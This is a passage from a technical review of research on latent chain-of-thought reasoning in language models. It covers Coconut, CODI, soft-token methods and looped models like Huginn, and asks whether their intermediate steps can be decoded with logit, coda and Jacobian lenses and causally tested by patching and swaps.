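The noise also does damage unrelated to how much a model relies on the altered tokens. The accuracy of the model that writes its steps fell to almost zero when only the token before the answer received noise, even though the model could still read the earlier steps. SIM-CoT's 10.1% on GSM8K is also far below the 28.8% that Wei and colleagues report for a Llama trained to answer directly. A model that could answer from the question alone should score higher than 10.1% unless the noise had disrupted its processing. Replacing the latent tokens with ones from other problems would be a fairer test of reliance.

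On ProsQA, a model may store readable steps that it doesn't use. SIM-CoT trains every latent token so that a decoder can recover the matching step, yet noise lowered the Llama version's accuracy on ProsQA by only 2.4 points. Cui and colleagues didn't measure decoding there, but if the decoder worked, it would show a complete and correct chain that the model hardly needs. Even with an explicit target for each latent token, the model didn't have to rely on the steps it had learned to store.

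They also conclude that stronger supervision leaves less room for alternative solutions. They sampled 100 final answers per problem and counted the different ones. On GPT-2, a modified Coconut gave 15.8 different answers on average, SIM-CoT 13.6, CODI 13.0 and CoLaR 3.2. This order doesn't match the strength of supervision, because SIM-CoT is more strongly supervised than CODI but gave more different answers. On Llama, CoLaR also gave more than CODI (7.6 compared with 6.4). The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from CoLaR on GPT-2, which solves only 18% of the problems.

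In a related experiment that matters more for decoding, Cui and colleagues let the modified Coconut carry out the first step in latent form and then sampled the rest as text. Over 100 samples, the next written step took 18.8 different forms on average, compared with 3.7 when the first step was also text. A latent token may therefore leave many continuations open, and a search among its ten highest-ranked tokens can find the gold value even if the model could still continue with a different value. The variety didn't make the model more accurate, since the most common final answer was correct for 44.2% of the problems with the latent step and 44.1% without it. The extra continuations may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than a useful search.

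### No training, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compare models with very different training histories. They ask whether a latent token can be in superposition, meaning that its hidden state encodes a distribution over several possible continuations in terms of vocabulary tokens.

The first method tested, Soft Thinking, needs no additional training. At each step it averages the embeddings of the most probable words, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the result as the next input. If a model gives "24" a probability of 0.7 and "20" a probability of 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "24" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "20". In QwQ-32B, a pretrained reasoning model, the entropy of the logit-lens readings changed from layer to layer in almost the same way as with ordinary words. Replacing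 a soft token with its most probable word also changed the hidden states little, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the original states and the new ones.

One reason is that the inputs were hardly mixed. The weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96-to-4 split between two words. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also tested mixtures that gave 3, 10 or 15 words equal weight, but these still collapsed to nearly one word in the middle layers. With three-word mixtures, QwQ-32B solved 94.0% of the mathematics problems in MATH500, compared with 97.1% with ordinary words.

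They attribute the collapse to next-token pretraining, which rewards a model for settling on one word. In Pythia-1B, the entropy of the final prediction for mixed inputs fell gradually during pretraining, while in a network with random weights it stayed near the maximum. This comparison gives their explanation limited support, because a random network makes high-entropy predictions for any input. We would also expect a trained model to have low entropy in its last layer, whatever its middle layers contain.

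Even so, the result complicates Dilgren and Wiegreffe's warning. If ordinary pretraining pushes hidden states towards single words, some of the natural-language prior in a fine-tuned Coconut model comes from GPT-2's pretraining and not from the gold traces. A model that learned latent reasoning during next-token pretraining wouldn't necessarily have a weaker prior. But the models in this experiment had never learned latent reasoning, so the experiment can't show what happens when training encourages a model to use its hidden states differently.

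Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2 on ProsQA using Coconut. They then removed all the latent tokens and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

| Base model | Writes its steps | Coconut | Coconut without latent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
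| SmolLM2 (360 million) | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The largest loss was 1.0 percentage point. This agrees with the early-stopping tests on GPT-2 and Llama and adds a third model family. Latent tokens may still matter for a few problems. On a separate set of 500 problems, the fine-tuned model answered 17 correctly with latent tokens but incorrectly without them.

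The logit lens gives a consistent picture. In one example from the paper, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The correct next entity is "wug", "zug" is a wrong neighbour and "blicket" is the target. In GPT-2 with written steps, the correct next entity had most of the probability until the last step, when the target did. In Coconut, the target dominated from the start. The lens read the answer from the latent tokens, but the model had already found it and barely needed those tokens. These probabilities are shares among the entities in the problem, so they don't show how much probability went to other words.

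The models trained from scratch behaved very differently. They were small GPT-2-style transformers with a 40-token vocabulary, and they used a simplified version of ProsQA. During latent reasoning, the correct next entity had the largest share of the probability, but the wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. The two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without latent tokens. The table also gives the average of three runs with different random seeds.

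| Layers | Main run: with → without latent tokens | Average of three runs: with → without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% → 13.8% | 96.0% → 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.2% → 16.0% | 96.9% → 33.2% |
| 8 | 95.2% → 53.0% | 83.4% → 67.9% |
| 12 | 91.2% → 34.1% | 71.7% → 54.4% |

The drop to 13.8% was thus unusually large, although the two-layer models clearly depend on their latent tokens. The evidence for deeper models is mixed. According to the main text, greater depth doesn't lead to shortcuts, but in the repeated runs the average drop shrank to 15 points with eight layers and 17 with twelve, and the twelve-layer drop varied by 27 points between runs. On three-step problems, the lens also showed the target early in the deeper models, without the intermediate entities. The appendix describes this as a shortcut that depends on depth.

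Width also affected how much models relied on latent tokens. Two-layer models with 64-dimensional hidden states reached 64.9% with latent tokens and 62.3% without them, so the same curriculum doesn't always produce this reliance. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues kept the number of parameters at about 15 million, a wide two-layer model lost 65 points without latent tokens, while a narrow twelve-layer model lost 2.

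### Gold steps in the from-scratch curriculum

The models trained from scratch still learn from gold traces, because their curriculum trains them to predict the i-th node on the path after i latent tokens. For Rex, the correct output after the first step is "wug", the label of a gold step. The model never learns from the whole written trace at once, but it receives every part of it over the course of training. This is arguably stricter step supervision than in ordinary Coconut, where the remaining steps and the answer all contribute to the loss.

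In one comparison, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of written traces. They first trained some of the small models to write out the gold steps, then applied the latent curriculum. This extra training had little effect on the lens readings, apart from slightly more probability on the correct next entity. But models with and without it received the label of every step, so we can't infer from this comparison what the lens would show without any gold steps.

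The curriculum could also explain the apparent superposition more simply. If the model has narrowed the next entity to "wug" or "zug" but hasn't yet identified which one leads to the answer, it should divide its prediction between them. This division satisfies the definition of superposition, but it doesn't show that the model follows both paths and compares the results.

The removal test has a related problem. ProsQA offers two answers, so guessing should give about 50%. If the simplified task keeps this format, an accuracy of 13.8% suggests that the model often names something other than the two options. The curriculum could explain this, because it teaches the model to output an early node when it has had few latent tokens. Part of the drop may therefore come from the model naming an early node instead of choosing between the two answers.

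A result from Cui and colleagues suggests that the curriculum matters more than whether the model was pretrained. They changed two parts of Coconut's training on ProsQA, again starting from pretrained GPT-2. They kept examples from earlier stages in later ones, and in the early stages they applied the loss only to the next step, not to the answer. With both changes, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 4.4% when there was noise in the latent tokens. With either change alone, it stayed above 93% despite the noise.

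A fine-tuned model can depend heavily on its latent tokens. Cui and colleagues argue that models trained with ordinary Coconut learn to shortcut directly from question to answer because the final answer appears in the loss at every stage. Predicting only the next step removes that opportunity, and the from-scratch curriculum does something very similar. The contrast between fine-tuned and from-scratch models may therefore come from the choice of targets. Because both curricula use gold steps, we can infer little from this contrast about how a model would reason without them.

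### Latent reasoning learned from rewards

Reinforcement learning can do without written solutions, because it only needs to check the final answer. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in this way on mathematics problems. Like Soft Thinking, their method uses a weighted average of word embeddings as the next input, but it adds random noise:

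next input = Σ p(v) e(v) + noise

Here p(v) is the probability of word v and e(v) is its embedding. The noise makes the model produce different chains for the same problem. For each problem, the procedure samples 32 chains and rewards each according to its final answer, with a small reward for a wrong answer in the correct format. It then makes chains with above-average rewards more likely. This stage uses no gold traces. The chains can be hundreds of tokens long, whereas Coconut and CODI usually use six.

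On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained with soft tokens reached 77.2%, compared with 75.9% for one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on words. Both models wrote out their reasoning in normal text at inference. This generally worked better than using soft tokens there, so the best version of the method produces reasoning that people can read.

These models are also a poor test of a weak natural-language prior, because they started as instruction-tuned models that already wrote out solutions, and the prompt told them to show their reasoning. Their soft tokens are averages of word embeddings by construction. Butt and colleagues' program relies on this to decide when to end a chain. It takes the most probable word at each soft token and stops when these words form the phrase "The final answer is:".

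Their analysis of the trained models concerns the entropy of the predictions. Soft-token training preserved the entropy pattern of the original Llama models, while ordinary reinforcement learning made their sampled predictions much more certain. These entropy results don't show whether a soft token contains an intermediate result or whether the model uses it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues list these models among those that researchers should examine next.

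Related methods also stay close to words. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) uses mixtures mainly to encourage exploration during training, and its models write ordinary text at inference. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to Soft Thinking. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its chains still averaged about 6,500 tokens, so a search designed for six latent tokens would have far more places to find a number by chance. The models that Cywiński and colleagues worry about would instead feed their hidden states back directly and learn from rewards alone, without written reasoning to imitate.

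### Whether any comparison isolates the traces

None of these comparisons removes gold traces while keeping architecture and accuracy the same. CODI and SIM-CoT on Llama nearly match in architecture and accuracy, but both learn from traces, and the test measured sensitivity to noise instead of decoding. The comparison of from-scratch models with and without a writing phase keeps the architecture the same and includes logit lens readings, but both versions receive gold steps. Liang and Pan did remove the trace loss from a fixed architecture. Their result would settle whether gold traces inflate the results on that task only if the two versions were equally accurate, because the lens can't detect a value that the model fails to compute.

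Equal accuracy is hard to achieve on school arithmetic, where Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 solved less than half as many problems when trained without the staged written steps. Comparing the models only on problems that both solve would help, but most of these would be easy and might not require latent reasoning. Liang and Pan's modular arithmetic task is more promising, because a small transformer learned to compute the intermediate values without written steps. Researchers could train latent-token models on short versions of that task with gold traces, with different but equally valid traces, and with answers only. The answers-only training would have to exclude shorter sequences, because their answers are the intermediate values of longer ones.

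## Decoding studies of ordinary pretrained language models

Ordinary pretrained models can sometimes answer two-hop questions in a single pass. For example, completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers can decode "Texas" from the hidden states and show that the model uses it, then intermediate steps can be readable without a gold trace for each problem.

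### Comparing prompts with the logit lens

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their 45,595 prompts cover 52 combinations of relations. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They took the hidden state at the end of the song title, read the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", and compared it with the value for a prompt about the singer of "Thriller".

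If the model recalled nothing about the singer, the original prompt would give the higher value about half the time. At the best layer, it did so for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. Changing the relation instead, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", gave 63% and 76%.

A success in this test means only that "Stevie" scored higher than it did with the other song, not that it ranked near the top of the vocabulary. The 71% result comes from the smallest model's last layer, so it may just reflect a prediction that the text will name the singer after describing him. The 63% result is better evidence because it comes from layer 20 of 32.

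To test whether the model uses the bridge entity, Yang and colleagues calculated the effect of nudging the hidden state in the direction that makes "Stevie" more probable. They counted a success if the output would become more similar to the model's output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 50% in a randomly initialised model. Use of the bridge entity therefore did not increase with model size, although recall of it did.

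In the smallest model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests when the researchers changed the song. They compare this with the 25% expected if each test were a coin toss. However, two unrelated tests with pass rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed in about 45% of cases, so the joint rate adds little evidence that the two hops work together. The joint rate varied widely between relations, exceeding 64% for 12 of the 52 combinations in the largest model. Even for those combinations, the researchers did not replace Stevie Wonder with another singer and check whether the model named that singer's mother.

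### Decoding with the model's own layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes on six LLaMA and Pythia models. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they took the hidden state at "Imagine" and inserted it into a prompt that lists names with short descriptions. They counted the bridge entity, John Lennon, as decoded if the model then wrote about him. They tested questions that each model answered correctly and questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

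| Model (layers) | Bridge entity decoded: correct / wrong answers | Average layer where it first appears: correct / wrong | Wrong answers fixed by some back-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% |
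| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% |

The bridge entity usually appeared early, at layers where it was not among the top tokens of a vocabulary projection. Biran and colleagues conclude that the early states already encode it. But at those layers, the state at "Imagine" may also contain "the performer of", which attention can bring in from earlier positions. The layers that process the inserted state could then retrieve "John Lennon" even if the state did not already encode it.

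They also counted a question as a success if any one of about 3,000 attempts worked. For each of the 32 layers in the original run, they inserted the state at every layer of the new prompt and sampled three continuations. A good baseline would be how often the same procedure returns the performer of a different song.

Decoding the bridge entity did not reliably predict a correct answer. In LLaMA 3 8B, the entity could be decoded equally often when the answer was correct and when it was wrong. Biran and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes identifies the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. In four of the six models, the entity appeared later on average when the answer was wrong, though the difference was small in LLaMA 2 7B.

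They tested this idea by back-patching, copying a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one in the same prompt so that the model can process it again with layers it has already passed. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers (last column of the table) when the researchers chose the best pair of layers for each question. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and no single pair would do as well. Still, a model is unlikely to produce the right name by accident, so the result supports the idea that some failures come from running out of suitable layers.

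They also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the final position, seven layers at a time. Combining this with two decoding checks, they detected relevant information moving between the positions in 71 to 97% of cases. Their interventions are therefore evidence that early layers resolve the first hop and later layers the second. However, each intervention changes much more than the performer's identity, so none of them tests whether the model would name someone else's spouse if John Lennon alone were replaced.

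### Memorised answers

A model may complete the Dallas prompt correctly because it has often seen "Dallas" and "Austin" in the same documents. Its intermediate activations could even decode as "Texas", since Dallas is strongly associated with Texas, without the model using that association to find the answer. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by shortening the prompts. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question. This removes some shortcuts, but it could miss a memorised link between Imagine and Yoko Ono that produces the answer only when the full prompt is present.

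Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used a stricter filter. They kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. The Dallas question would almost certainly fail this test. Their own example, which asks where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, also fails because many documents mention her alongside the answer, the United States, for other reasons.

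The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions. The researchers counted only questions for which a model knew both single facts, and they discarded answers that it could guess from a shortened prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% correctly without writing out the intermediate step, and GPT-4o answered 7.6%. When GPT-4o could write its reasoning, it answered 92.8% correctly.

On a comparable dataset without these precautions, the average success rate was about three times as high. Memorised shortcuts probably explain much of this gap, but names that appear together in documents may also be better known, which could make the facts about them easier to combine.

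The type of bridge entity made a much larger difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered 83% and 85% of questions correctly when it was a country, but only 7% and 6% when it was a year. The overall rates mostly reflect performance on year questions, because there are 6,975 of them and only 166 country questions. Both models date from 2024, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for current models.

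Yang, Kassner and colleagues then applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B and decoded the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Models generally reason less successfully with years, so this result is expected if failures to decode the bridge entity often mean that the model skipped that step. Part of the difference may also arise because there are few countries, so a model asked to describe an unclear state may be more likely to name the correct country by chance than the correct year.

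OLMo 7B allows a more direct check for shortcuts, because its developers published all its training text in order. For 110 two-hop questions, OLMo knew both single facts at some point during pretraining and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the two facts first. The subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. These few successes are hard to explain by memorisation, and they show the ability to answer two-hop questions emerging in pretraining, without later fine-tuning.

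### Replacing the bridge entity

If researchers replace Texas with California in a model's internal representations, a model that finds Austin through Texas should answer "Sacramento", while one that has memorised the link from Dallas to Austin should still answer "Austin". This is the same test as replacing 16 with 20 in CODI's latent tokens, and it can succeed even when the question would fail the SOCRATES filter.

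In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied the Dallas example in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace how interpretable features inside a model influence one another and the output. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by altering the features. They could observe and manipulate an internal step that represents Texas. This is evidence that the model used real two-hop reasoning on a question whose answer is easy to memorise, but a single example can't show how often models reason this way.

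Gurnee and colleagues tested more questions with the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For one prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped only the components of the hidden states along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

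They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to the answer implied by the new bridge entity in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Swapping the corresponding logit lens or tuned lens directions worked much less often in all three models. Because each trial has a specific predicted answer, this is much stronger evidence of use than the nudges or back-patches in the earlier studies.

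The swap could still succeed for the wrong reason if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", since replacing "spider" with "ant" might then insert part of "6" directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers themselves and comparing the layers at which each intervention worked. Swapping the bridge entities took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

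In another experiment, they represented each bridge entity without relying on the lens. They averaged hidden states from prompts that imply the same entity in different ways, then subtracted the average over all entities. Lens directions accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance in these vectors. But across 90 prompts, swapping this part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the lens part fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. For these questions, the model seems to mainly use the part of the representation that the lens can read.

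The lens also showed the intermediate results in a longer chain of reasoning. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. At the last position, the lens's top token was 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching gave the same order. This arithmetic problem is more like the pens problem than the spider question is, and the model solves it without latent tokens or loops.

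In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero when they did this across the widest range of layers. On GSM8K, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that writing lets the model store in text what it would otherwise have to keep in its hidden states.

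### When no bridge entity appears

As with Huginn, when a lens finds no intermediate step, the step may be missing or the lens may be unable to detect it. Comparing lenses on the same prompt shows that the second can happen. On the prompt that requires identifying Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color" even before "Mars". The logit lens also found "Mars" in the later layers, but it returned only meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the network. A researcher who checked only the middle layers with the logit lens would have found no sign of reasoning.

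Even the Jacobian lens misses information that a model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with a fixed line width and asked it to continue them. The model broke its lines at roughly the right place, so it must have tracked line length in some form. But the lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked the model for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

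When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was readable whether it had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal representation changed its answer when it had to name the language, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. A readable concept can therefore affect one task without affecting another, so a causal test on one task doesn't show that the model uses the concept in the other.

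The lens seems to work less well for numbers. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of one concept, such as France, with that of another, such as China, in prompts that asked for different facts about the concept. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked most reliably for countries, and number words were among the least reliable categories. The lens's directions for number words were only weakly present in the hidden states even before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that don't match the words. Either explanation would make arithmetic harder to read than geography, and most studies of Coconut and CODI decode arithmetic.

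In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoid relying on memorised facts by putting all the necessary information in the prompt. In one of their family stories, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth. The model must then complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories contain chains of two to ten relations, and every answer is a single token.

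In pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens began to return family relations with high probability about two-thirds of the way through the network, though the depth varied between model families. The lens would not have shown an intermediate relation that a model worked out and used before that point. It could also show an answer that the model didn't give. On ten-relation stories, the top token for Phi-4-Reasoning was correct in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the output. The researchers think this is partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model had learned.

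In several of the larger models, the correct answer to short stories appeared a few layers earlier than the answer to long ones. We would expect this if the models combined the relations one after another, but the evidence is indirect because Curth and colleagues looked for the final relation, not the intermediate ones. Long stories could also take more layers to process for other reasons. They also cite a 2025 study in which Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that later layers combine intermediate results on multi-hop questions. That study averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, which may have hidden the effect.

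### Whether readable steps need gold traces

The swap experiments count against the strongest version of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's explanation, that intermediate steps are readable only when a model's latent reasoning has been trained on gold traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses bridge entities that are readable, and it was trained without Coconut's curriculum or CODI's teacher. But it is a production model that received further training after pretraining, so these experiments can't show that pretraining alone makes such steps readable.

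Pretraining text also contains a great deal of written reasoning, some of which spells out the steps that researchers look for, as in "Dallas is in Texas, so the state capital is Austin". Simpler sentences may be enough to make these steps decodable. After "the state containing Dallas", a text may well continue with "Texas", so the next-token loss rewards a hidden state that the output matrix can decode as "Texas". The loss does the same for an intermediate number in a calculation only if the training text includes that number. The bridge entities in these studies may therefore be unusually easy to decode with vocabulary projection.

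The SOCRATES filter can help separate these explanations because it excludes questions whose subject and answer appear together in a training sequence. A written solution to a two-hop question would normally name both, so the filter also excludes questions with written solutions in the training text. OLMo's 13 successes therefore occurred without written solutions to those questions, although its training text included written reasoning about other things. But Yang, Kassner and colleagues report decoding the bridge entity in Mistral, whose training text they couldn't check, not in OLMo's 13 successes.

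Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on their family stories with a loss on the answer token only, so the models never saw the intermediate relations written out. They updated all the weights in one version and used LoRA in the other, which adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices, here only those in the attention steps. Both versions learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on. But family relations became readable at much earlier layers in the fully trained models, while with LoRA they appeared at about the same depth as before fine-tuning.

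So two models can solve the same task but differ in how early the logit lens works, even when neither learned from gold traces. Traces are therefore only one of several influences on readability. However, the training used family-relation words as answers, which could have pushed earlier states towards those words. The fully trained models also lost their general language ability, so they are a poor guide to ordinary pretrained models.

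A direct test would take a model with public training data, decode the bridge entity on questions that pass the SOCRATES filter, and then replace it with another entity. If the answer changed as predicted, the model would be using an intermediate step that can be decoded, without having seen a written solution. OLMo 7B answers too few of these questions to support firm conclusions, so the test would need a more capable model with public training data.

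## Direct vocabulary readings of looped models pretrained on text

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of vocabulary projection to look for intermediate steps in Huginn, a looped model, and found little. Ordinary pretrained models can hold such steps in a readable form and use them. Looped models run many more layers for each token, so we might have expected their steps to be at least as easy to find.

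### Opposite readings of one state

Each loop of Huginn runs through the same four layers, R1 to R4. The output of R4 goes back to R1 or, after the last loop, to the coda. Most of the experiments used 16 loops, with readings after every layer.

Lu and colleagues applied both the logit lens and the coda lens. The coda lens first sends the state through the coda layers C:

CodaLens(h) = softmax(W Norm(C(Norm(h))))

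During training, the coda received states only from R4, but the number of loops completed beforehand varied widely. The coda lens on R4 therefore returns what Huginn would have predicted if it had stopped at that loop. Using the lens on R1, R2 or R3 gives the coda a kind of input it never received in training.

The test questions combined three one-digit numbers, as in "What is (9 + 8) * 2?". The prompt had an instruction and four examples that gave only the answer, which made the model respond immediately. The table shows the five highest-ranked tokens in one example after 16 loops.

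| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Given the same R4 vector, the logit lens returns unrelated words and the coda lens returns only digits. Over 100 questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens at R4 could begin a whole number, compared with almost none of the logit lens's. The pattern was reversed at R1 and R2. A researcher who used only the logit lens and looked only at the ends of loops would have concluded that Huginn wasn't working with numbers.

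Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs from the other layers because its output has to serve both the next loop and the coda. This is plausible because the coda translates R4's states during training, so the output matrix never has to read them directly. It is harder to explain why the output matrix can read digits directly from R1 to R3, since no loss applies to those states and the matrix normally receives only what the coda has processed. A state can evidently be readable even if training doesn't require it to be. Von Busch (2026) also needed the coda to get interpretable readings from Huginn in *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour replication published by BlueDot Impact. In the readings made with the coda, the third digit of 732 + 359 changed from a wrong 0 to the correct 9 at loop 23.

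However, digits are weak evidence of reasoning. The coda lens's list for R4 contains five of the ten digits, and any given digit would appear in such a list half the time even if the state encoded only that a digit comes next.

### Looking for the intermediate result first

Lu and colleagues tested whether Huginn works step by step on problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. They kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose two results were different single digits. They then tracked the ranks of both digits from loop to loop, applying the logit lens at R3 and the coda lens at R4 because those layers had been the easiest to read. If the model worked step by step, the 6 should rise towards the top before the 7.

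This did not happen with either lens. Both digits rose together in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. The other layers showed no such order either. But in most examples, the two digits swapped ranks around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, and leave the question to later work. However, when nearly all the top candidates are digits, a small change in the scores is enough to swap two of them.

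The baseline was the rank of the word "the", which any digit should outrank when the prompt calls for a number. A digit that is neither the intermediate nor the final result would have been a better comparison. The curves are also averages over 67 questions, so they could hide an intermediate result that appears briefly, at a different loop in each question.

A more serious limitation is that they decoded only the last position of the prompt. In "(2 + 5) − 1", the closing bracket comes before the subtraction, so the model could compute 7 at the bracket and later copy it through attention, much as ordinary models resolve the first hop of a multi-hop question at an earlier word.

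Looped models can learn to spread their computation across positions in this way. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two small looped models to follow chains of relations between entities, with a loss on the final answer only. In one model, the intermediate entities appeared one after another at the answer position, where the logit lens identified them every time. In the other, each entity appeared at the position of the relation that leads to it, with a peak probability of about 0.9 or higher, even for steps beyond the longest chain in training.

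Liang and colleagues confirmed by patching that the second model used these states. When they replaced the state at the fifth relation with one from a run that started from a different entity, the final answer changed as predicted in 73.4% of 64 cases. A search limited to the answer position could easily miss a chain like this.

### Whether there were steps to find

Huginn answered only 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly, or about 380, and the other criteria reduced these to 67. Every answer in this subset is a single digit, so a guess would be right about one time in ten. Some of the 67 may therefore be lucky guesses, and the model may have memorised others. Restricting the analysis to correct answers was sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the model reached them in two steps.

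Huginn's results on GSM8K also suggest that its loops do little multi-step reasoning on these problems, since adding loops helped only slightly when the model couldn't write its steps. Without written steps, its accuracy rose from 3.11% with four loops to 4.93% with 32, or from 41 to 65 correct answers out of 1,319, and going up to 256 loops brought no further gain. With written steps and 64 loops, it scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under lenient marking.

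The Jacobian lens did show intermediate results in the right order when Claude Opus 4.5 solved a similar problem. Because Opus 4.5 is also far more capable than Huginn, we can't tell whether the model or the lens explains the different result. Still, the comparison suggests that Huginn should first be tested on problems it solves reliably.

The logit lens itself could also be at fault, because it can miss steps that looped models take. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on a task where the correct value at every step is known. The model receives the shuffled links of a closed chain of 16 nodes and a starting node, and must name the node a given number of hops away. They applied the training loss only after the last loop. On four-hop questions, linear probes could decode every intermediate node in the right order in most training runs, but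 the logit lens recovered every hop in only one run per loop setting.

To check that the model used these states, Sesodia and colleagues replaced them with states from a run with the same chain but a different starting node. The model then completed the other run's walk and gave that run's answer. In two of three training runs, this worked in every case if they replaced the states after the second loop or later, and in the third it worked after the sixth. In a stricter test, they used states from a run with a different chain, and the model produced the predicted combination of the two walks in only one of five training runs. The copied states may therefore contain more than the current node.

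Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have found so little partly because of their choice of lens, since Lu and colleagues trained no probes. Sesodia and colleagues also point to Huginn's training, in which the number of loops varies at random and the gradient passes through only the last eight. Their own models always ran the same number of loops, and trained on questions of every length from one to 15 hops, so each intermediate node was the answer to a shorter question. Text pretraining isn't this systematic, and they don't claim that the same orderly steps would form without such training.

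Lu and colleagues recommend activation patching as the next step. Their evidence counts against an ordered sequence of word-like steps at the answer position. It provides little information about other positions or other directions in the hidden state, and none about harder problems that a better looped model could solve.

### When looped models settle on a token

Olszowiec and colleagues compared eight looped models: four versions of Ouro, plus LoopUS, Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that receives the text again in every loop. They read each state only at the end of a loop, through the model's own output path, which for Huginn includes the coda. They argue that this needs no approximation because every loop ends at the same place in the network as the final loop. In an ordinary transformer, the output matrix never receives middle-layer states during training.

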